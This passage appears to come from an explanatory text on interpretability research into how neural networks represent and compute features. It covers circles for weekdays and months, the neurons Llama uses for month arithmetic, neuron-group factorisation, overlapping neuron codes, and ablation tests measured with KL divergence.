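On a twelve-hour clock, 10 has coordinates (0.5, −0.87) and 5 has coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). The identities give (0, 1), the point at 90°, which represents 3. The sum, 15, wraps round to 3 without a separate step to subtract 12.

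To score a possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. This is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, like the March readout. One frequency w isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The main network used five frequencies, each a whole number k of turns per 113 steps, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 out of 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the same answer scores only 1.4 out of 5, because its score at k = 35 is −0.99.

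The layer had 512 ReLU neurons, and Nanda and colleagues could describe 433 of them well with a single frequency each. The cosine and sine of the sum were each encoded as a direction, a weighted sum over many neurons, rather than in a single neuron. For example, 44 neurons had the frequency k = 14. Keeping only the ten directions for the five frequencies halved the network's error measure. Removing those ten made the network do worse than uniform guessing, which is strong evidence that it used these coordinates.

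A ReLU doesn't multiply, so it is less obvious where the products in the identities come from. One can see the principle by imagining a neuron that squares its input:

(cos x + cos y)² = cos²x + cos²y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)

Only cos(x + y) is useful here. Neurons with different preferred angles produce the other terms at different angles, so a suitable weighted sum cancels them. A ReLU can play the same role because its curve contains a component like a square. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) supports this account. It reports that neurons sharing a frequency have evenly spread angles and similar strengths, and that a trained network still performed perfectly after the researchers replaced its ReLU with various other functions. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with random angles and suitable output weights give the right answer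 with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows.

The trigonometric method is one of several solutions. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can lead a network to a different mechanism, and *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained alone doesn't necessarily settle on one frequency. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method outside small transformers, in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

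### Circles of weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for circles in language models trained on ordinary text. They grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by similarity and plotted the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some groups show weekdays or months around a circle in calendar order. (GPT-2 also has neurons that several weekdays share and others that respond to only one.)

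A feature is irreducible if no rotation of its axes splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be a reducible pair if knowing one gives no information about the other. The cosine and sine that encode a month are not independent, because a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0. They are also active together, since neither is zero for most months.

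To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then found the plane in which the activations at the weekday or month word best fit a circle. They moved the activation to another day's or month's point on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the layer's whole activation.

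A model can also have a circle that is not much use for the task. GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions.

### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers rather than by rotating around a twelve-month circle, as the results above suggest a language model might. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

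The researchers located the addition with distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in a layer's activations that carry one piece of information, such as the starting day. They copy only the part of the activation along those directions from one prompt to another, and adjust the directions until the model answers as if only that information had changed. On the weekday task, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could replace either the starting day or the number of days with about 98% success each. They could replace the answer equally well just after that MLP. The addition therefore happens largely in that MLP, at the last token of the prompt.

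Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the model's running state, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Feucht and colleagues calculated what fraction of each vector's length lies within the directions that carry the answer. They kept neurons that scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. A random vector would score about 0.06 for the 16 directions in the addition task. This left 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons for ordinary addition. The same test picked out 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

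The 28 neurons fall into groups whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases. Each group also writes to a plane in which the sum appears as an angle with the same period. For example, the sum for four hours after 18:00 is 22, which is at 2/10 of a turn (72°) on the period-10 plane and 2/5 of a turn (144°) on the period-5 plane. The output vectors of a group's neurons add up to a vector at the right angle, so no single neuron needs to point in that direction.

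These neurons can multiply more directly than ReLU neurons because each computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth function and multiplies the result by the other sum. In 17 of the 28, one sum depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the number of hours to add. In one period-5 neuron, for instance, one factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other is active when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five.

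The periods suit base-10 numbers and don't match the 7 days, 12 months or 24 hours of the tasks. To check that the model represents a number at this stage, Feucht and colleagues copied the answer directions from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt. After copying from "six months after August", the model tended to output 14. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting those where it strangely added 100, as in 114 instead of 14. It also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, which both lead to September and would share a point on a twelve-month circle.

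Copying in the other direction also worked. When the sum from "6+8=" was copied into a month question, the model answered February, and such transfers succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. The model's errors also fit this account. On month questions, it was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the answer wrapped into another year. Rotation around a circle would make both kinds of question equally easy.

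The researchers also changed the 28 neurons directly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for additions of up to one full cycle, or for numbers from 1 to 100 in ordinary addition:

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 active in the layer's MLP | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 |
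| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 |

Removing the layer's other 14,308 neurons does far less harm than removing these 28, so general damage to the layer can't explain the result. Reversing the signs of the 28 neurons does more harm than setting them to zero. This makes sense if they encode positions on circles, because a reversal moves each group's contribution to the opposite side of its circle. That shifts the sum by 5 on the period-10 plane but by 2.5 on the period-5 plane, so no whole number fits both planes.

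The 28 neurons are probably not the complete set. When only they are active, most of the errors that appear involve two large numbers, which suggests that the threshold left out some neurons with long periods. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) report that a different method, which ranks neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, recovers between 61% and 93% of the neurons.

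The weekday results are also less consistent than the rest. The transfers between weekdays and sums make sense only if Monday counts as 5, but another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, and Feucht and colleagues don't claim to understand the numbering. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards.

This finding limits what the earlier circles show. Llama-3.1-8B has a circle at the word for the starting month or weekday. But at the last token, where the addition happens, a circle for the answer doesn't appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18. Engels and colleagues changed the starting word in early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their experiment shows that later layers get the starting day or month from the circle, but the result would have been much the same if those layers had then converted the day or month into a number and added.

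### When a circle is more than a plot

A ring of points in a plot can reflect patterns in the training data even if no later layer reads an angle from it. Changing the month code would test whether a later layer does. If so, reversing the sign of B while keeping A fixed should turn March into November and February into December, but leave January and July unchanged, because B is zero for both. Rotating the point by 30° should move every month forward by one. Changing the point's distance from the centre should leave the month the same, and a change of equal size outside the plane should have little effect on which month the model reads.

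Engels and colleagues tested how angle and distance affect Mistral 7B's answer by placing the weekday activation at 100 angles and at distances from 0 to twice the circle's radius. These points include the mirror images produced by changing the sign of one coordinate. The model's answer depended on the angle. The researchers set everything outside the plane to its average, so the experiment shows that the plane can determine the answer by itself, but it doesn't rule out that the model normally uses other copies of the day as well.

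Researchers disagree about whether the positions between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday, and they took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt this interpretation. Exact clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

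They also used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to the next day. The model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equal move along a direction outside the plane that distinguishes early from late changed it by one to two hours.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the ring in layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day's angle and quickly between days. Doing the same in layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother change, which may be why earlier work found the ring continuous. When a sentence left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed near one day's angle and moved towards the centre as the uncertainty grew, rather than settling between the two days. The angle therefore seems to indicate which day, and the distance from the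 centre partly reflects how definite it is, much as in the month code, but with only seven angles in normal use.

These results may not extend to continuous quantities such as colour, since there are only seven days to represent. Gupta and colleagues also found that the model's scores for the weekday names account for much, but not all, of the step-like pattern.

None of these experiments found one neuron for the cosine and another for the sine. There is little reason to expect such a pair in the running state of a transformer, which, like the word embeddings in the first section, has no privileged basis. To show that two particular neurons encode the coordinates, one would have to move the answer around the whole circle by changing those two while holding all the others fixed.

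The smallest group in Llama's addition layer consists of two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. They push the model's state in opposite directions, and setting just these two to zero shifts probability from the correct month to its neighbours. But this pair needs only one coordinate. With a period of 2, the sine is sin(πn), which is zero for every whole number n, so the only positions on the circle are two points on a line.

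## How larger groups build related features

In Llama's addition layer, months, weekdays and hours depend almost entirely on neurons from the same set of 28. One neuron can serve many features if each feature has its own group of neurons. Many groups are available because the number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of neurons. Four neurons form six pairs, and 50 neurons form more than two million groups of five.

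### Features as weighted groups

An MLP layer's output is the sum of the vectors that its neurons add to the model's running state:

output = Σ aᵢvᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is its fixed vector. Suppose v₁ makes all weekday names more likely, v₂ favours "Monday" over "Tuesday", and v₃ does the opposite. The activations (1, 1, 0) then favour "Monday" and (1, 0, 1) favour "Tuesday", and neuron 1 contributes to both. A feature can therefore be a list z of weights, one per neuron, most of them zero. Its effect on the running state is Σ zᵢvᵢ.

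To find such lists without deciding in advance what to look for, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF). They recorded one layer's activations on many tokens and put them in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then chose a number of features, k, and looked for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

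A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, with one weight for each neuron, and the corresponding row of Y holds that feature's strength at every token. The activations at a token are then approximately a sum of the features, each multiplied by its strength there. The highest entries in a row of Y indicate what the feature responds to. For one feature in Llama-3.1-8B, they came from passages containing "resonates" or "resonating".

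The entries of Y can't be negative, so the method can add a feature to a token but never subtract it. Shafran and colleagues expected this to produce features that correspond to recognisable parts, just as an older method had isolated eyes and noses in images. The older method doesn't allow negative numbers in its features either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that this doesn't suit neurons whose activations can be negative, since forcing them to be positive may distort the data. SNMF allows negative numbers in Z but not in Y.

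### Factoring a small matrix

Three neurons and three tokens are enough to show the method:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Neuron 2 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | −1 | 6 | 2 |

Suppose tokens 1 and 2 each contain only one feature. We can take the first column as feature P = (2, 3, −1) and half of the second as feature Q = (2, −1, 3). Token 3 must then be pP + qQ for some strengths p and q. Neuron 1 requires 2p + 2q = 4 and neuron 2 requires 3p − q = 2, so p and q are both 1. Neuron 3 confirms this, because −1 + 3 = 2. The columns of Z are P and Q, and Y is

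| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The two features share neuron 1, while neuron 2 favours P and neuron 3 favours Q.

However, another factorisation is also exact. It keeps Q and replaces P with P − Q = (0, 4, −4). Token 1 is then (P − Q) + Q, and token 3 is (P − Q) + 2Q. Every strength is still zero or positive, but now only Q involves neuron 1. A factorisation alone therefore can't prove that two features share a neuron. To prove that, one has to change the neurons and observe what happens to the output.

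For a real layer, the algorithm starts with random numbers and alternates between two updates. With Y fixed, it computes the Z that makes the squared error as small as possible:

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The small constant λ keeps the inverse stable. With Z fixed, it then updates Y:

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the division and square root also apply entry by entry. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X, and [X]₋ keeps the sizes of the negative ones. ZᵀA measures how well each feature matches each token, and ZᵀZ measures how much the features overlap. No entry of Y can become negative, because the update only multiplies it by zero or a positive number.

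At token 2, feature Q has strength y and feature P has strength zero. The match between Q and the token is 2×4 + (−1)×(−2) + 3×6 = 28, and the match between Q and itself is 14. The update is therefore y ← y√(28/(14y)), which simplifies to y ← √(2y). Starting from y = 0.5, the first three updates give 1, 1.41 and 1.68, and y converges to the correct value of 2.

The final step in each round makes the groups small by keeping only the 1% of entries in each column of Z with the largest absolute values and setting the rest to zero. In a Llama layer with 14,336 neurons, this leaves about 143 neurons in each feature. Shafran and colleagues kept 5% in GPT-2 because its layers are narrower.

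### Detection and steering

Shafran and colleagues extracted between 100 and 400 features per layer from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, using only 200 sentences about 20 concepts, written by GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers first tested whether each feature detects what it appears to detect. GPT-4o-mini described the feature from the passages where it was strongest, then wrote five new sentences that fit the description and five unrelated ones. For each sentence, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the feature and the activations at every token and kept the highest value. They then averaged these values for each set of sentences. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the fitting sentences' average to the unrelated sentences' average. Averages of 0.5 and 0.1, for instance, would give ln 5, or about 1.6.

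More than three quarters of the features scored above zero. Mean scores in Llama fell from about 3 in the first layer to about 0.5 in the last. Overall, the features did about as well as those from large, publicly available sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and better than those from SAEs of the same size that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same 200 sentences. But SAEs normally learn from far more text. The small ones were hard to train and tended to learn features that were active too often or never. Their poor results suggest that SNMF works better with little data, but don't show that it finds better features in general.

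The second test was steering, in which the researchers amplified a feature while the model continued the words "I think that". They tried seven strengths in both directions, with eight continuations each. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The researchers combined the two ratings using the harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low, and the final score was the result for the best combination of strength and direction.

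In Llama and Gemma, SNMF features scored higher than SAE features in every layer tested. They also often matched or beat difference-in-means, which takes the average activations on sentences about a chosen concept and subtracts the average on unrelated sentences. This is a strong result because only difference-in-means uses a concept chosen in advance. The scores were low, though. SNMF's averages in Llama ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a possible 2.

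Shafran and colleagues found that keeping 1% of the neurons gave the best steering scores in all five Llama layers where they compared different percentages. Keeping 10% gave slightly better detection in four of six layers, so the smallest groups are not best for every purpose.

The comparison between methods also has weaknesses. Each unsupervised method produces its own features and descriptions, so the methods were not necessarily steering towards the same concepts. A language model wrote the descriptions and gave the ratings. Its ratings agreed well with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.8), but on only 50 examples. All the benchmarks used fewer than 500 features, whereas SAEs can have many thousands. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that large-scale comparisons are still scarce.

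Other researchers have used the method to erase knowledge of a concept from a language model (*Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, 2026). They factorise MLP activations on text with and without the concept, find the features specific to the concept, and edit the weights of the neurons in those features.

### Shared and private neurons

Shafran and colleagues studied how related features divide up their neurons, using the days of the week as an example. They counted how many of the most heavily weighted neurons each pair of features shared. The seven day features shared many more neurons with each other than with randomly chosen features. Saturday and Sunday shared additional neurons, as did the five working days. These counts concern the neurons that produce the day features, whereas the circles in the previous section show how the days are arranged in activation space.

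They then went beyond counting and changed the neurons in GPT-2 Large. In one experiment they amplified the neurons shared by all seven features, and in the others they amplified the private neurons of a single day. The table gives the change in each day's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability:

| Amplified neurons | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
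| Shared | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Monday only | 2.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Wednesday only | −2.7 | −3.2 | 2.5 | −2.7 | −4.3 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Friday only | −2.9 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −1.6 | 1.3 | −1.9 | −2.6 |
| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
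| Sunday only | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.6 |

The shared neurons raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. An increase of 5.8 makes a token about 330 times as likely relative to any token whose logit stays the same. Each day's private neurons raised that day's logit, and they lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. In the two exceptions, Thursday's neurons raised Wednesday's logit by 0.6 and Saturday's raised Sunday's by 0.7.

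Tuesday's neurons raised Tuesday by only 0.5 but lowered every other day by at least 2.2, so they distinguish Tuesday mainly by lowering the other days. If the effects add, amplifying the shared neurons and Tuesday's together would raise Tuesday by 6.2 and the next-highest day, Friday, by 3.6. Shafran and colleagues did not report this combined test.

The experiment supports a real division of labour, because choosing different features for the analysis could not by itself have changed the model's output in these ways. But it used only one prompt in a small, old model, and the paper gives no comparison with amplifying random groups of the same size.

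Shafran and colleagues also looked for broader groups by repeatedly factorising Z itself, with fewer features each time. In GPT-2 Small, features for individual days merged into features for the middle or end of the week, and then into one for days in general. To check whether such merging is common, they compared the tokens that broad features promote with those that the narrower features merged into them promote. In Llama, a broad feature's 50 most promoted tokens included 46% of the top tokens of its narrower features, compared with 5% for unrelated features. The figures for Gemma were 37% and 0%.

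Some of this overlap comes from the method itself, however. The second factorisation expresses each narrow feature as a sum of broad ones, so a narrow feature and its broad features would probably promote some of the same tokens even if the hierarchy were meaningless. A stricter control would merge random sets of features and measure the overlap the same way.

### Feature channel coding

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) look for groups in a network's weights instead of its activations. In what they call feature channel coding, each feature has its own pattern of neurons, or code. All the inputs the feature depends on connect to the neurons in its code, and each of those neurons computes the feature separately. For the AND of two inputs, each neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), like the AND neuron in the earlier XOR example.

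Codes can overlap, so a few neurons can compute many features. With four neurons, we can give each of six features a different pair:

| Feature | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |

Suppose each feature is the AND of its own two inputs, so there are 12 inputs. Each neuron belongs to three codes, so it adds up the six inputs for those features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The readout counts a feature as present if both neurons in its code are active.

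| Inputs that are 1 | Neurons 1 to 4 | Features reported |
|---|---|---|
| Both of A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | A |
| One of A, one of B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | None |
| Both of A, one of B | 2, 1, 0, 0 | A |
| One each of A, B and D | 1, 1, 1, 0 | A, B and D |
| Both of A, both of F | 1, 1, 1, 1 | All six |

In the second row, neuron 1 is active even though neither A nor B is present, because it responds the same way whether or not its two inputs belong to the same feature. Neurons 2 and 3 stay at zero, which prevents an error. The code fails in the fourth row, where three half-complete features activate all of each other's neurons and the readout includes three features that aren't there. It also fails in the last row, where A and F are present but the other four features are not.

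Larger codes in a wider layer make such errors less likely. Two random groups of five neurons out of 50 share half a neuron on average, so it takes many stray inputs to activate a whole code by accident. In theory, the number of features can then far exceed the number of neurons. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes earlier constructions by Adler and Shavit in which the number of features grows almost as fast as the square of the number of neurons, provided the network applies a threshold after each stage to remove noise.

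### Codes in small trained networks

These constructions show what a network could do, so Adler and colleagues trained small networks to see whether similar codes arise without anyone designing them. One network had 16 inputs and one hidden layer of 16 neurons. It had to output "true" if both inputs in at least one of eight pairs were true, as in (x₃ AND x₁₁) OR (x₉ AND x₁₃) and so on.

The two inputs in each pair had positive weights to the same subset of the neurons that push the output towards "true". The code for x₃ AND x₁₁ was neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the code for x₉ AND x₁₃ was 0, 6, 8 and 14. Neuron 4 belonged to four codes. The network had twice as many neurons as features, so it could have given each feature its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that it didn't because many more solutions have overlapping codes, so training is more likely to find one of those. This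 fits the finding by Lecomte and colleagues that neurons can become polysemantic even when there is no shortage of them.

Other neurons push the output towards "false" and help cancel the noise from overlap. The inputs x₃ and x₄ belong to different pairs but both activate neurons 0 and 4, which creates a weak false signal. They also both activate neuron 3, which has a strong negative effect on the output. The weights from x₃ and x₁₁ to neuron 3 have opposite signs, so when those two inputs are present instead, their effects on neuron 3 largely cancel and the correct signal gets through.

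The codes are regular enough to recover the formula from the weights alone. Adler and colleagues ignored the signs of the weights and paired each input with the other input whose weights were most similar. This method almost always found every pair if the network had seen enough training examples to learn its task.

They then made the task harder, with clauses of four inputs each, and increased the number of clauses until the networks failed. With 16, 32 or 64 neurons, errors began to build up at about the point where there were as many clauses as neurons. A simple count explains why. Suppose there are j neurons, ℓ inputs and k clauses. About half of the neurons push towards "true", and each of these has positive weights from about half of the inputs, which gives jℓ/4 positive weights in all. (If all the weights were positive, a neuron couldn't distinguish four inputs from one clause from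 four inputs from different clauses.) A clause needs four positive weights to include one neuron in its code, so the average code has room for about

jℓ / 16k

neurons. With 32 of each, this is two. Errors appeared once the measured average fell below 1.5 to 2, and the networks had no other method to fall back on. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) supports the idea that crowding is the problem. When its researchers doubled the number of neurons but kept the same number of nonzero weights, clear codes appeared for every clause, whereas the original network had them for only some.

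In a last task, closer to vision, the network had to detect whether a row of 128 zeros and ones contained four consecutive ones. Such a run can start at 125 positions. On average, the code for a position had about 13 neurons and shared two or three of them with any other given code. Only 70 of the 128 neurons belonged to any code, fewer than the number of positions they represented. By checking which codes were active, Adler and colleagues could identify the exact positions of all the runs in 83% of cases, even though they had trained the network only to answer yes or no.

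Adler and colleagues' networks never learned more clauses than they had neurons, but a more recent network computed more functions than it had neurons. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, introduced in the section on difference and combination, trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 inputs. Each input activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the strongest output was always the one for that other input. Which feature the network reads therefore depends on which neurons are active, and much less on their exact activations.

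Overlap still causes errors in this network. An active input affects the outputs for inactive inputs through the neurons they share, and the network compensates by making all its outputs slightly too small. The researchers also designed codes by hand, with five neurons for each input. Random codes produced 1.9 times the trained network's error, while codes that used every neuron equally often and overlapped as little as possible produced 1.12 times its error.

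All of these trained networks have a single hidden layer of at most 128 neurons and an artificial task with a known answer. Adler and colleagues leave to future work the question of how far large networks compute this way. In the weekday groups in GPT-2, each feature also has its own partly shared set of neurons, but Shafran and colleagues did not test whether those neurons each compute the same function.

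### Groups in image classifiers

*NeurFlow* groups neurons in image classifiers by the visual features they share. It starts from a neuron the researcher wants to explain, such as the output neuron for "bee", and finds the 50 image patches that activate this target most. To estimate how much each neuron in the previous layer contributes, it scales the activations up from zero in small steps and averages the effect on the target. It keeps the 16 neurons with the largest contributions and repeats the process for each, one layer further back.

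The 50 top patches for each of the 16 neurons may show several unrelated things. *NeurFlow* next splits each neuron's patches into clusters that produce similar activations, then groups neurons that have similar clusters. A neuron that responds to both dog noses and metal poles could therefore be in one group for noses and another for poles.

The researchers tested the method on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). Removing the chosen neurons almost always changed a target's top patches more than removing the same number of random neurons did, and it reduced accuracy much more. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, removing the chosen neurons reduced accuracy on the classes concerned to nearly zero, while removing random neurons had little effect.

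The estimated contributions of single neurons had a correlation above 0.6 with their actual effects on the target's top patches in every layer. For larger groups, the researchers summed the individual estimates, and the correlation weakened as the groups grew towards 50 neurons. This could mean that neurons compensate for one another or act in combination, so their separate effects don't add up to their joint effect.

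To measure whether an image contains a group's feature, *NeurFlow* divides each neuron's activation by its maximum and takes the geometric mean of the results. Three neurons with scaled activations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 score 0.20, while their ordinary average is 0.60. One inactive neuron can therefore make the score low, much as the four-neuron code requires every neuron to be active.

The researchers used this score to investigate why ResNet50 sometimes labels images "bee" when they contain no bees. One late layer had separate groups of neurons for bees, pink petals and green backgrounds. Most of the mislabelled images scored high for petals and green backgrounds. When the researchers switched off the neurons in those groups, the network stopped labelling the images "bee", while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. These results show that the neurons contribute to the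 mistake, but not that the groups are labelled correctly. To check the labels, the researchers looked at which images lost the most support for "bee" when they switched off each group, and found that these images did contain the corresponding petals or green backgrounds.

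## Testing a group by removing its neurons

In the "bee" example, researchers learned what the petal and background neurons contributed by switching them off. Recording the neurons' activity would not have been enough, because later layers may use only one of the neurons that are often active together, or none of them. Suppose neurons A and B both have activation 1 on every weekday and 0 on everything else, and the later layers receive 3A + 0B. Their correlation is 1, but removing B would change nothing in the later layers.

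### Necessity, sufficiency and KL divergence

A group of neurons is necessary for a prediction if ablating the group changes the prediction substantially. It is sufficient if the prediction remains when researchers keep the group and ablate a chosen set of other neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that neither property implies the other. A neuron with an exact copy elsewhere is sufficient but not necessary, while an AND needs all of its inputs, so no single input is sufficient.

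Both definitions need a measure of how far a prediction has moved. A language model's prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each possible next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln[p(t)/q(t)]

where p(t) is the probability of token t in the intact model and q(t) is its probability after the ablation. If the intact model gives "apple" 0.9 and "pear" 0.1, and the ablation makes them equally likely, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If the ablation swaps the two probabilities, it is 1.76. Identical predictions give zero, and there is no upper limit.

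When the intact model is certain of one token, the divergence is −ln q for that token. A divergence of 0.2 then means the token keeps a probability of 0.82, 0.7 means about 0.50, and 4.56 means about 0.01.

### The interaction of two ablations

Let E(A) be the harm from ablating neuron A, E(B) the harm from ablating B, and E(A, B) the harm from ablating both. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

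I(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

Suppose both neurons are on and together produce an output of 1, which falls to 0 when the computation fails:

| How the output depends on A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each adds one half | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| It needs both (AND) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A positive interaction usually means that the neurons can replace each other. Zero means that their effects add, and a negative value means that they depend on each other, so each contributes less once the other is removed. These signs are opposite to those of the information measures from the section on difference and combination. Two copies carry only redundant information but have a positive interaction, and the AND pair carries synergistic information but has a negative one. Terminology also varies between papers,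 so each paper's formula is worth checking. *Hedonic Neurons*, for example, calls positive values of its own ablation measure synergy and negative values redundancy.

The best-studied interactions in a real model involve attention heads in GPT-2 small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", and three heads called name movers help write that name to the output. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) removed heads by replacing their outputs with those from a prompt with different names. They measured how much the correct name's logit fell relative to the wrong name's. Removing a head called L10H2 lowered the correct name's relative logit by 0.05 on its own, but by 0.31 when the name movers had already been removed, an interaction of +0.26. They also tested 36 pairs in which an earlier head helps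 locate the repeated name and a later head uses that information. All 36 interactions were negative, and the strongest was −0.50.

Interactions between neurons are not always this orderly. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured them for 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B, using 16 prompts. The largest were between late layers. But the sum of the interactions on each prompt had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what the single-neuron effects did not explain.

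### Finding candidate groups

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs, so nobody can test them all. Shilov and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, developed neuron community discovery to pick out groups worth testing. They ran the model on ten million passages, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. At the last token of each, they scored every MLP neuron by

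score = |h · ∂ln p(ŷ)/∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the most probable next token. The second factor is the rate at which that token's log probability changes with h. The product estimates how much the log probability would change if h were zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a rate of 0.3 scores 0.6, while a more active one with an activation of 5 and a rate of 0.01 scores only 0.05. The researchers listed the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

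Shilov and colleagues then built a graph linking neurons that appear together on prompts' lists more often than chance predicts. Suppose one neuron is on the lists for 10,000 of the ten million prompts and another is on the lists for 20,000. By chance, both would appear on about 20 lists, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. If they share 200, the count is about 40 standard deviations above expectation. They kept links between neurons that shared at least five prompts and whose count was at least eight standard deviations above expectation.

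The researchers used the Leiden community detection algorithm to divide the graph into groups with strong internal links. They pooled the results from six resolution settings, which control how finely the algorithm divides the graph. They excluded 17 "always on" neurons, which had appeared in the lists for more than 20% of prompts, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

For the causal tests they used another ten million prompts. Each test sets neurons to zero at the last token, in some or all of the layers that the group spans:

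| Test | Neurons set to zero in those layers | Required KL |
|---|---|---|
| Group necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the always-on ones | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the group and the always-on ones | At most 0.2 |

The layer test excludes layers that hardly affect the prediction, because any group would look sufficient there. The researchers say a group explains a prompt if it passes all three tests in the same layers.

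### Redundant voting after "an"

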